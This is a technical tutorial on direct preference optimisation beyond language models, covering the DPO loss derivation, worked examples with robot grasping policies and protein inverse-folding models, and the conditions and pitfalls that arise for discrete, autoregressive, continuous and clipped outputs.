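# Direct preference optimisation for generators other than language models

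## Preference comparisons and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a generative model on comparisons between pairs of outputs. Each comparison consists of an input, two outputs, and a label marking the better output. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed the method for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Until then, developers had mostly used reinforcement learning for this job. DPO replaces it with an ordinary loss function that depends only on the probabilities that the model and a frozen copy of it assign to the two outputs. Many models outside language also assign probabilities to their outputs, and researchers have since applied DPO or closely related methods to robot controllers, protein design models and image generators.

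### Conditional generators and preference pairs

A conditional generator is a model that, given a context x, defines a probability distribution over outputs y, usually written π(y|x). The generator being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and is written π_θ, where θ are its adjustable parameters.

A chatbot is the familiar case. Its context is the conversation so far and its output is a reply, which it produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the token probabilities, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out:

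π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

A robot policy can have the same form. In *TBD-VLA* (2026), the context is a camera view, the state of the robot's joints and a written instruction, and the output is a short sequence of future movements. *TBD-VLA* divides the range of each movement coordinate into bins and gives each bin a token, so a movement has a probability in the same way as a sentence. According to *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), 256 bins per coordinate is typical, and the open model OpenVLA represents them with the 256 least-used tokens in its language model's vocabulary.

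Protein design is an example further from conversation. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) uses the model ProteinMPNN as its example, which takes a protein's three-dimensional backbone as context and outputs a sequence of amino acids. A good sequence folds into the given shape. Biologists call this task inverse folding.

A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same context, a winner y_w and a loser y_l. A person often picks the winner when the outputs come from a chatbot, but another program can do this for proteins. In *Protein Inverse Folding From Structure Feedback*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2025) sampled candidate sequences from an inverse-folding model, predicted each one's shape with a folding model, and derived the preference labels from the predicted shapes.

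To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about how judgements arise. The common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It posits a hidden reward r(x, y) for every output and takes the chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ to be

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a chance of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the gap in Elo points between two players predicting how often one beats the other.

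The formula depends only on the difference in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every output for a given context changes no prediction. The derivation of DPO relies on this. The Bradley–Terry model also restricts how preferences between different pairs can relate. If judges prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time, because the reward differences add. Judges who chose A over C only 75% of the time would violate the model even though their ranking is consistent. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measured such violations by how far the log-odds around triangles of outputs are from summing to zero, and showed that a larger network does not remove the error they cause.

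### The two-stage route

Before DPO, the usual way to use preference pairs was to fit a reward model and then run reinforcement learning against it. This approach had early successes on problems without text. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The researchers fitted a neural network to these choices under the Bradley–Terry model, then used a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to train the policy to maximise the predicted reward. Most tasks needed between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback. About an hour was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip, which had no ready-made reward function.

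The reward-fitting stage minimises

L_R = −E[log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l))],

where r_φ is the reward network, E is an average over the collected pairs and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the network gives winners much higher rewards than losers.

Developers of language models kept both stages and added a restraint to the reinforcement learning. A reward model is reliable only near the outputs on which people trained it, and a policy free to chase its score will drift into regions where the score means little. The policy therefore pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the generator from before preference training. For a context x, the objective is to maximise

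J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)].

Both averages are taken over outputs y drawn from π. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. β sets its weight, so the policy can move further from the reference when β is small.

Maximising this objective by reinforcement learning is laborious because the policy has to generate new outputs throughout training for the reward model to score, and the standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), has many settings to tune. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the two-stage route needs four models in memory at once, while DPO needs two.

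### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the same objective J and solves it on paper. Collecting the terms inside the average gives

J(π) = −β · E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x, y)/β].

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The partition function Z(x) is the sum that makes the new probabilities total one (for continuous outputs an integral takes its place). Taking logarithms of the definition shows that log π_ref + r/β equals log π_r + log Z. With that substitution, the objective becomes

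J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

The term β · log Z(x) does not depend on π. The other term is never positive and reaches zero only when π and π_r are the same distribution, so π_r is the optimum. This distribution multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward. If one output's reward exceeds another's by β, the odds of the higher-reward output relative to the other are e (about 2.7) times what they were under the reference distribution.

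This solution was known before DPO, but computing with it was expensive because of Z(x). A protein of 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences, roughly 10^130, and nobody can sum over them. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

r(x, y) = β · log[π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

The partition function is still there, but it depends on the context alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and when both outputs belong to the same context, the two copies of β · log Z(x) cancel:

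P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ(β · log[π_r(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π_r(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

DPO needs both outputs in a comparison to share the same context, because the partition functions of two different contexts would not cancel in the formula. Christiano and colleagues could compare clips that began from different situations because their reward model scored each clip separately.

What remains is to put the trainable policy π_θ in the place of the unknown optimum and choose θ so as to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. This gives the DPO loss:

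L_DPO = −E[log σ(β · log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])].

The log-ratio of an output y is log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). Multiplied by β, it is the output's implicit reward, and the margin is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. The DPO loss is the reward-fitting loss L_R with the implicit reward in place of a separate reward network. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that if the reference model gives every output a positive probability, any reward function equals some policy's implicit reward up to a term that depends only on the context, so this substitution loses no generality in principle.

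*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows, however, that the equivalence with the two-stage route can fail when no value of θ gives the optimal policy. Its example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, a uniform reference model, and a policy with one parameter whose three probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, minimising the loss raises θ, because the first response has the higher reward. But raising θ also lowers the probability of the second response, which is the best of the three, and the average reward falls below that of the untrained model. All the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards, so bad labels do not cause the failure.

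### The gradient

Training changes θ in small steps against the gradient of the loss. Write m for the margin. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), and the reference terms inside m are constants, so

∇L_DPO = −β · E[σ(−m) · (∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x))].

The bracket gives the direction of the update, and a step against the gradient favours parameters that make the winner more probable and the loser less probable. The factor σ(−m) scales the update. It is near 1 when the loser's implicit reward is far above the winner's, one half when the two are equal, and near 0 when the winner's is far above the loser's. Most of the training signal therefore comes from pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly.

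Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important in practice. They also tried raising the log-probability of winners and lowering that of losers without the weight. On the summarisation task, this version produced text that repeated the word "when" line after line.

The gradient also shows how DPO can restrain the policy without an explicit KL term in the loss. The margin m is β times a difference of log-ratios, and the gradient is weighted by σ(−m), which shrinks as the margin grows. A modest departure from the reference is enough to shrink this weight when β is large, but the policy has to move much further when β is small. Since the reference probabilities never change, Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, recommends computing them once before training and storing them, which halves peak memory.

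### A worked example with three outputs

For example, a robot policy might choose whether to grasp a mug by the handle, from above or from the side. For one camera image, the reference model gives these grasps probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A person watches two attempts and prefers the handle grasp to the grasp from above. In this example, β is 0.5. The policy has one adjustable score per grasp, and it converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

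Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so all log-ratios and the margin are zero. The loss is then log 2 ≈ 0.693 and the weight σ(−m) is 0.5. For a policy of this kind, the bracket in the gradient is +1 for the winner's score, −1 for the loser's and 0 for the remaining one. Multiplying by β and the weight gives +0.25, −0.25 and 0. With a step size of 2, the update raises the handle score by 0.5 and lowers the score for grasping from above by 0.5.

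| Grasp | Reference probability | Probability after one update | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the handle (winner) | 0.200 | 0.353 | +0.569 | +0.285 |
| From above (loser) | 0.500 | 0.325 | −0.431 | −0.215 |
| From the side (not compared) | 0.300 | 0.322 | +0.069 | +0.035 |

The margin is now 0.285 + 0.215 = 0.5. The policy's implied probability that the person prefers the handle grasp has risen from 50% to σ(0.5) ≈ 62%, and the loss has fallen to 0.474. The weight has fallen to 0.378, so another update on the same pair moves the scores by 0.378 instead of 0.5. After that update, the probabilities are 0.486 for the handle grasp, 0.210 for the grasp from above and 0.303 for the grasp from the side, and the loss is 0.348.

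Suppose instead that, after the first update, a second person judges the same two attempts and prefers the grasp from above. With this label, the margin is −0.5, the loss is 0.974 and the weight is 0.622. The second label now pushes the model back towards the grasp from above more strongly than the first label pushes it away. If the two labels keep appearing equally often, the margin settles at zero.

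The side grasp also became slightly more probable in the first update, although it had not been part of any comparison. The grasp from above lost 0.175 and the handle grasp gained only 0.153, so the remaining 0.022 went to the side grasp. The loss does not directly limit how much probability moves to outputs outside the comparison, because it depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared outputs, and both can lose probability while that ratio improves.

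Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an extreme case with three actions. The reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only pair ranks the first action above the second. A policy with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, even though the reference model never takes the third action. The optimum π_r gives that action zero probability, because it multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor. With a finite set of pairs, minimising the DPO loss is therefore a weaker requirement than maximising J.

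### The first tests

The derivation refers to y only through π_θ(y|x) and π_ref(y|x), so it applies to any generator that can supply those two numbers. In the original paper, which appeared in May 2023, Rafailov and colleagues trained only language models, with up to 6 billion parameters, on three tasks: continuing film reviews in a positive tone, summarising Reddit posts, and answering single questions from users.

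On the film reviews, where a sentiment classifier served as the true reward, DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model. On the summaries, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's output beat the human-written reference about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. But Xu, Fu and colleagues later tuned PPO more carefully and found that it outperformed DPO in all their tests on dialogue and code. All these experiments used text, and Rafailov and colleagues left "training generative models in other modalities" to future work.

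## What a generator must supply for the loss to apply

The derivation of DPO relies on five conditions, and each comes in at a particular step.

### The conditions and the steps that need them

The loss contains log π_θ(y|x) for both outputs of a pair, so it must be possible to compute the policy's log-probability for a given output, along with its gradient with respect to θ for training. Some image generators turn random noise into a picture in one pass through a network. They produce samples easily, but there is usually no practical way to compute how likely they are to produce a particular picture, and without that the loss cannot be evaluated.

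Masked protein language models also fail here, though less obviously. They learn to fill in hidden amino acids from the visible ones, so they give a probability for each position but no readily computable one for the whole sequence. *Preference-based Antibody Expression Ranking* (2026) therefore replaces log π(y|x) with a pseudo-log-likelihood, the average over positions of the log-probability of the amino acid there given all the others. This is not generally the logarithm of a probability distribution. Suppose a protein has two positions that always match, with AA and BB equally common. Each letter determines the other, so AA and BB each get a pseudo-likelihood of 1, for a total of 2. The pseudo-log-likelihood can still be useful for ranking, but the derivation no longer shows that minimising the loss leads to the optimum of J.

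The reference model must be able to score the same outputs as the policy. A frozen copy of the policy can always do this, but a different model may not be able to. For example, a molecule generator that has no symbol for bromine cannot score a molecule that contains it. Rafailov and colleagues had a related problem with their dialogue data, because the model that had written the responses was unavailable. They fine-tuned a public model on the winning responses as a substitute, so that the reference would at least resemble the source of the data.

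The winning and losing outputs must share a context so that the partition functions cancel. This condition is easy to meet for a chatbot, because one can send the same prompt twice. If a robot knocks over a mug on its first attempt, however, someone has to reset the scene before the second attempt for the two to form a valid pair.

The reference must also give positive probability to every output the policy may need. Writing the reward in terms of the optimal policy involves dividing by π_ref(y|x), and Hu, He and Wipf (2024) state this assumption at that step in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*. The example from Xu and colleagues showed that the optimal policy gives zero probability wherever the reference does, while a minimiser of the DPO loss may not. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a minimiser can differ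 from the optimal policy in this way only on outputs that do not appear in the data.

Most discrete generators, like the grasping policy, turn scores into probabilities with a softmax function, which never returns exactly zero but can return very small numbers. An output that starts out a million times less probable than a rival needs a reward 13.8β higher to become equally probable, since e^13.8 is about a million. If the pairs come from the reference model, they will almost never include such an output.

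Finally, some setting of θ must reproduce the optimal policy, because the loss substitutes π_θ for π_r. Consider a robot whose two arms must both reach to the left of an obstacle or both to the right. The reference model picks each of the four combinations with probability 0.25, and the true reward is 1 when the arms match and 0 when they do not. If the policy chooses each arm's side independently, the probabilities of the two matching combinations have the same product as those of the two mismatched ones, so the policy cannot favour both matching combinations over both mismatched ones. When the data contain equal numbers of all four matched-against-mismatched comparisons, the gradients cancel and DPO leaves the policy unchanged, although judges prefer the matching combination 73% of the time. A policy that chooses the second arm's side based on the first arm's can learn the task.

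According to Gopalan and colleagues, minimising the DPO loss in such cases selects the implicit reward, among those the policy family can express, whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones in KL divergence. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data, so collecting more comparisons of one kind can change the resulting policy even when all the labels are accurate.

Hu and colleagues point out that training settings such as early stopping and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) also restrict which policies can be learned. In a simulation with three responses, they added the same penalty to the DPO loss and to the reinforcement-learning objective with the true reward. Without the penalty, the two methods gave almost the same policy, but the policies differed more as the penalty grew.

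Continuous outputs add further conditions on densities, which the next section covers.

### Computing the probability of a discrete output

The simplest discrete generator gives each candidate a score s(x, y) and applies one softmax to all of them:

π_θ(y|x) = exp(s(x, y)) / Σ_y′ exp(s(x, y′)).

A recommender that picks one item from a catalogue can work this way. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the loss subtracts the loser's log-probability from the winner's:

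log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x) = s(x, y_w) − s(x, y_l).

The loss needs log π_θ(y|x) only up to an additive term that is the same for every output y in context x. With a catalogue of a million items, computing the policy's part of the margin therefore takes two scores instead of a million.

Sentences and proteins have too many candidates for a single softmax over all of them, so autoregressive generators build the output piece by piece, with a softmax at every step. To score a given output, one feeds it to the network and adds the logarithms of the step probabilities. A chain of four amino acids with step probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.25 has probability 0.01 and log-probability −4.6. The softmax denominators no longer cancel when two outputs are compared, because after the outputs diverge, their softmaxes depend on different prefixes.

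The result is the exact probability of generating that output, as long as scoring uses the same settings as sampling. *Expanding the Decision Space of Pretrained Models through Structured Re-Decoding* (2026) reports a test of this on ProteinMPNN, the inverse-folding model, with the order of positions fixed, the noise on the backbone coordinates switched off, and the probabilities rescaled to the 20 standard amino acids. The log-probabilities from sampling and those computed separately differed by less than 0.000005.

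The test had to fix the order because ProteinMPNN can fill in a protein's positions in any order. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment*, for example, draws a new random order at each training step. In principle, the order doesn't change a sequence's probability. For a two-letter sequence, P(first) · P(second | first) and P(second) · P(first | second) both equal the joint probability. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the argument to longer sequences, assuming the model captures the conditional probabilities accurately.

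Trained networks meet that assumption only roughly. *Order Matters* (2015) compared separate language models trained on the same text in different word orders. Natural and fully reversed order both gave a perplexity of 86 (lower is better), but reversing the words in groups of three gave 96. A single network that handles many orders can also give the same sequence different probabilities under different orders. Park, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Inverse Folding for Peptide Design with Diversity-regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore treat ProteinMPNN's log π(y|x) as a random quantity, and they estimated its spread by scoring each test sequence under 128 random orders. A peptide (a short protein) of 50 amino acids has about 3 × 10^64 orders, too many to average over, so their loss uses one random order at a time and scores the policy and the reference under that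 same order.

The policy and the reference must score a sequence in the same order. Suppose a sequence has log-probability −40 in one order and −42 in another. Before training, the policy and the reference are identical, so the log-ratio should be zero. If they used different orders, it would be 2 or −2, and this spurious difference would enter the margin as if training had already changed the policy.

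The argument becomes exact if the order d is treated as part of the context. With a fixed order, ProteinMPNN defines a proper distribution π(y|x, d), and the derivation applies to it with a partition function Z(x, d). The winner and the loser should then use the same order so that the partition functions cancel. This is easy in inverse folding because both sequences have the same length. Alternatively, a single order can be used throughout. *ProteinGuide* (2025), which steers ProteinMPNN by a different method, sorts the positions from left to right because imperfect training can leave the network's predictions dependent on the order.

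A similar precaution helps with text models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) estimates their log-probabilities by masking random parts of a response, and it uses the same masks for the policy and the reference. The two estimates then share much of their random error, so the log-ratio is less noisy without extra computation.

### DPO as the estimation of a ratio

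The margin depends on the policy only through the ratio of two probabilities. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, build their account of DPO on this fact. Let p be the true chance that y_w beats y_l. Setting the model's predicted preference equal to p and solving for the optimal policy π* gives

π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x) = [π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] · [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β).

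In the grasping example, the reference gave probabilities of 0.2 to the handle grasp, 0.5 to the grasp from above and 0.3 to the side grasp, so the ratio of the first two is 0.4. If three people in four prefer the handle grasp to the grasp from above, the odds p/(1 − p) are 3. With β = 0.5, the exponent 1/β is 2, so the target ratio is 0.4 × 3² = 3.6. If people split evenly between the side grasp and the grasp from above, the ratio of those two stays at its reference value of 0.6. The target probabilities for handle, above and side are therefore in the proportions 3.6 : 1 : 0.6. Since they sum to one, they are about 0.69, 0.19 and 0.12.

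The ratios between outputs' probabilities determine a distribution, so Kim and colleagues treat preference training as estimating a likelihood ratio. Logistic regression is a standard way to do this, and the DPO loss is logistic regression on pairs. Their method, Bregman Preference Optimization, generalises the DPO loss to a family of losses, one for each suitable convex function. All have the same minimiser if the model has enough capacity, but they weight confident and uncertain pairs differently.

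In practice, the choice of loss affects the results. On a dialogue task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as judge, responses from DPO beat the dataset's preferred responses 48.5% of the time, while those from the best loss in the family did so 57% of the time. Training runs evidently stop some way short of the optimum that the losses share.

### What the comparisons leave undetermined

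The calculation for the grasps worked because the comparisons linked all three of them. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, show what happens when an output has no such link. Their method trains policies on preferences between stretches of behaviour, and its basic loss resembles DPO's without the reference model. In their example there are three possible actions, and the data compare only the first two. The first action won c₁ times and the second c₂ times. With a constant α in the role of β, the loss is

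L = −c₁ · log σ(α · log(π₁/π₂)) − c₂ · log σ(α · log(π₂/π₁)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives α · log(π₁/π₂) = log(c₁/c₂). If each action won half the time, the two must have equal probability, but the data don't constrain the policy further. The policies [0.5, 0.5, 0] and [0.1, 0.1, 0.8] both meet this requirement. Both predict a 50% chance for every comparison and have a loss of 0.693 per comparison, but 80% of the time the second policy takes an action that nobody has judged.

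Adding a reference model multiplies the required ratio π₁/π₂ by the reference's own ratio, but the third action's probability still does not appear in the loss. That probability is unconstrained whether the labels all agree, as in the example from Xu and colleagues, or are evenly split, as they are here.

For a given context, two outputs belong to the same group if a chain of comparisons connects them. The data can determine the ratios between the probabilities of outputs in the same group, but not how much of the total probability each group receives. Park and colleagues trained on 211,402 peptide structures, with four candidate sequences for each structure and all six pairs of those sequences. For any one structure, these data can determine three independent ratios among four sequences, while a peptide of 50 amino acids has about 10^65 possible sequences.

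The starting policy and the way the network generalises determine which of the equally good policies training reaches. If the policy in the balanced example starts at [0.5, 0.5, 0], the gradient is zero and the policy does not change. In a large network, however, an update for one output also changes the probabilities of others. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that, in a small language model, probability rose on a response outside the comparisons.

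Hejna and colleagues break the tie by multiplying the loser's log-probability by a factor λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5 and α = 1, the loss per comparison becomes 0.88 for the policy [0.5, 0.5, 0] and 1.43 for the policy [0.1, 0.1, 0.8], so training favours the policy that puts all its probability on actions in the data.

### Labels that never conflict

If the first action wins every time, c₂ is zero and log(c₁/c₂) is infinite, so no finite log-ratio meets the requirement. Likewise, the DPO loss for a single pair, −log σ(m), keeps falling as the margin m grows, from 0.0067 at m = 5 to 0.000045 at m = 10. Training can always reduce it further by pushing the loser's probability closer to zero.

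It is common for a recorded preference to be 100% even if another judge would have disagreed, because some public datasets contain two responses per prompt and a single label. Hu and colleagues show that the minimisers of the DPO loss then do not depend on the reference model, whatever the value of β. Any policy that gives the losing responses zero probability and the winning responses positive probability minimises the loss.

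β still matters along the way, because a policy that stops at a given loss has moved further if β is small. But the policy stays near the reference largely because training stops early. Networks also share parameters across contexts, so opposing labels on similar contexts can hold the margins down much as repeated labels on one pair would.

### Preferences from people and from measurements

How often labels conflict depends on their source. People disagree most when two outputs are close in quality. In Rafailov and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries, two people agreed on the winner 65% of the time when a summary from DPO faced one from PPO at its best setting. They agreed 87% of the time when PPO at its best setting faced PPO at a much more random setting, which gave clearly worse text. If the judges were independent and all pairs in a contest were equally hard, each person would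 have picked the more popular summary 77% of the time in the first contest and 93% in the second. Under Bradley–Terry, these rates correspond to reward differences of about 1.2 and 2.6. The model suits this kind of judgement because the probability it gives each output approaches 50% as their rewards approach each other.

The Bradley–Terry model suits judges less well when they see no difference, because it has no outcome for a tie. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how near-ties affect DPO. For each sentence in a translation dataset, they sampled 32 translations and scored them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst made a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores made a near-tie. Adding the near-ties to the clear pairs kept the policy closer to the reference but made its translations worse. The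 ratio formula explains why the policy stayed closer, because p = 0.5 leaves the reference ratio unchanged. When they replaced Bradley–Terry with either of two extensions, from 1967 and 1970, that treat a tie as a third outcome, adding the same near-ties no longer reduced quality.

A scoring program can produce deterministic labels. Park and colleagues ranked peptide sequences by TM-score, a number up to 1 that measures how well a sequence's predicted shape matches the target. If the program always gives a sequence the same score, the higher-scoring sequence is preferred with probability 1, whether the two scores are 0.90 and 0.30 or 0.61 and 0.60. The Bradley–Terry model then does not describe how the labels arise, and no pair gives the log-ratios a finite target. DPO can still teach the policy a ranking, but the size of the implicit reward depends on the length of training as well as the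 quality of the output. The sentiment classifier in the original film-review test also produced deterministic labels.

To preserve the size of the difference between scores s_w and s_l, one can replace the hard label with a probability σ((s_w − s_l)/τ) and weight the two possible orderings in the loss by this probability and its complement. The parameter τ sets how large a difference must be to produce a strong preference. Bradley–Terry then holds by construction, and the loss is smallest at a margin of (s_w − s_l)/τ. With τ = 0.1, a lead of 0.60 in TM-score becomes a preference of 99.8%, and a lead of 0.01 becomes 52.5%. *Boltzmann-Aligned Inverse Folding Model as a Predictor of Mutational Effects* (2024) compares its method with an alternative, a weighted form of DPO that fits the model's distribution to measured changes in binding energy. According to Park and colleagues, this weighted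 form does not substantially outperform ordinary DPO.

Laboratory measurements lie between these cases. Repeating an assay gives a slightly different number each time, so outputs with similar scores sometimes swap ranks. Bradley–Terry is a reasonable approximation if the error is about the same size for all outputs. A simulator can make the same mistake on every run, so repeating runs does not average out its errors. Park and colleagues trained ProteinMPNN on structures and rankings from the folding program OpenFold. Ordinary DPO raised its average TM-score from 0.62 to 0.66 on other structures predicted by OpenFold, but only from 0.68 to 0.70 on structures from laboratory experiments. They think the gain was smaller probably because training relied on OpenFold's predictions.

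## Densities, shared base measures and finite normalisers for continuous outputs

A robot policy can output a gripper position as a real number instead of choosing among 256 bins. Every exact position then has probability zero, so the probability ratio in the DPO loss becomes zero divided by zero. Densities can replace probabilities, but their values depend on units and coordinates, which must be the same for the policy and the reference model.

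### Density and base measure

Suppose a gripper stops at a uniformly random point on a rail 100 mm long. It stops within a given 1 mm stretch with probability 0.01, and within a given 0.1 mm stretch with probability 0.001. In both cases, the probability divided by the length is 0.01 per millimetre. The density at a point is the limit of this quotient as the stretch around the point shrinks. The same density is 10 per metre. A density can exceed one because it becomes a probability only when multiplied by a length.

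A base measure generalises length by assigning a size to each set of outputs. The density p of a distribution P with respect to a base measure μ is the function that satisfies

P(A) = ∫_A p(y) dμ(y) for every set A.

The usual base measure for continuous outputs is Lebesgue measure, which is ordinary length, area or volume. Under counting measure, which gives the number of points in a set, the integral is a sum and the density of an output is its probability. *Empirical Risk Minimization with Relative Entropy Regularization* (2022) uses one formula for the discrete and continuous cases, with a different base measure for each.

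The density p is also called the Radon–Nikodym derivative of P with respect to μ, written dP/dμ. It exists if P gives zero probability to every set that has size zero under μ. If a gripper has a positive probability of stopping at exactly 50 mm, the distribution of its stopping positions does not meet this condition when μ is length, because a single point has length zero.

### The log-ratio in different coordinates

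A probability distribution can itself serve as the base measure. With the reference model in that role, the derivative dπ_θ/dπ_ref is the factor by which the policy changes the probability of a tiny neighbourhood of y. Its relation to ordinary densities has a short derivation. Let p_θ and p_ref be the two models' densities with respect to the same μ, with p_ref positive wherever the policy puts probability. Then

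π_θ(A|x) = ∫_A p_θ dμ = ∫_A (p_θ/p_ref) · p_ref dμ = ∫_A (p_θ/p_ref) dπ_ref.

The ratio p_θ/p_ref is the Radon–Nikodym derivative of the policy with respect to the reference, which does not depend on the shared base measure μ. The log-ratio in DPO is the logarithm of this derivative, so neither it nor the KL divergence depends on μ. The optimal policy has derivative exp(r/β)/Z with respect to the reference. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that the argument for this optimum extends from sums to integrals with the same algebra.

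A change of coordinates leaves the log-ratio unchanged for the same reason. Let v = φ(y) be a smooth, invertible re-expression of the output, such as a change from millimetres to metres. The density of v is

p_V(φ(y)) = p_Y(y) / |det J(y)|,

where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of φ, and |det J| is the factor by which φ stretches volume near y. This factor depends on the output and on φ, but is the same for every model. It therefore divides p_θ and p_ref equally and cancels in their ratio. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make the same point about methods that detect unusual data with a ratio of two densities. The cancellation requires the same coordinates for the policy and the reference.

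### Mixed coordinates in a squashed policy

Mixing coordinates is an easy mistake with robot policies that squash their actions into a fixed range. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, a reinforcement-learning method for continuous control, draw an unbounded number u from a Gaussian and use a = tanh(u) as the action, which always lies between −1 and 1. For one coordinate, their formula for the action's log-density is

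log π(a|x) = log μ(u|x) − log(1 − tanh²(u)),

where μ is the Gaussian density. With several coordinates, the last term becomes a sum over them.

Suppose a preference pair has u_w = 2 and u_l = 0, so the actions are 0.964 and 0. A program scores the policy after squashing, with the full formula, and the reference before squashing, with log μ alone. For the winner, tanh²(2) is 0.929, so the full formula's extra term is −log(0.0707) = 2.65. For the loser, it is −log(1) = 0. The program therefore adds a false margin of about 2.65β, even if the policy and the reference are identical.

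With β = 0.5, the false margin is 1.32. The weight σ(−m) on the pair starts at 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the pair has less effect on training. If the label were reversed, the weight would start at 0.79. The gradients of the two log-densities keep the same directions because the extra term does not contain θ. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) proves this for any smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

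The error also changes the policy that training converges to. If judges split evenly between the two actions, the computed margin settles at zero, so the true difference in log-ratios settles at −2.65. The odds of action 0.964 against action 0 are then about 14 times lower than under the reference, although the judges had no preference. The errors add up over coordinates. For a seven-jointed arm with every u at 2 in the winner and 0 in the loser, the false margin is 18.6β.

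This kind of error is easy to detect before training, because the policy is still an exact copy of the reference and any nonzero margin is a sign of it.

### Actions clipped at a limit

Many controllers clip actions instead of squashing them, so any value above 1 becomes exactly 1. If the reference policy draws u from a Gaussian with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.2, then 15.9% of its clipped actions are exactly 1. Because of these point masses at the limits, the clipped policy has no density with respect to length.

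*Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018) solves this by adding a point mass of one at each limit to the base measure. With respect to this combined measure, the density at each limit is the Gaussian probability beyond it, and the density between the limits is the ordinary Gaussian density. The policy and the reference both have densities with respect to this measure, so their ratio is well defined everywhere.

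Suppose training has moved the policy's mean to 0.9 and the recorded action is 1. The policy then reaches the limit with probability 30.9%, so the log-ratio is log(0.309/0.159) ≈ 0.67. A program that ignored clipping and used the two Gaussian densities at 1 would get 0.375. According to *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021), the same shortcut introduces significant bias into policy gradients, the updates that reinforcement learning uses.

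Alternatively, one can treat the clipping as part of the environment, as *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) does, and the unclipped u as the policy's output. The log-ratio of the Gaussian densities at u is then valid, but the data must include the unclipped values. In this example, the log-ratio is 0.5 at u = 1.05 and 1.125 at u = 1.3, although the robot makes the same movement.

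The two approaches agree at the optimum. The reward depends on u only through the clipped action, so the optimal policy multiplies the reference density by the same factor at every u beyond the limit, and the total probability there changes by that factor too. But a Gaussian policy can't match this optimum exactly, because the ratio of two Gaussian densities with different means varies with u.

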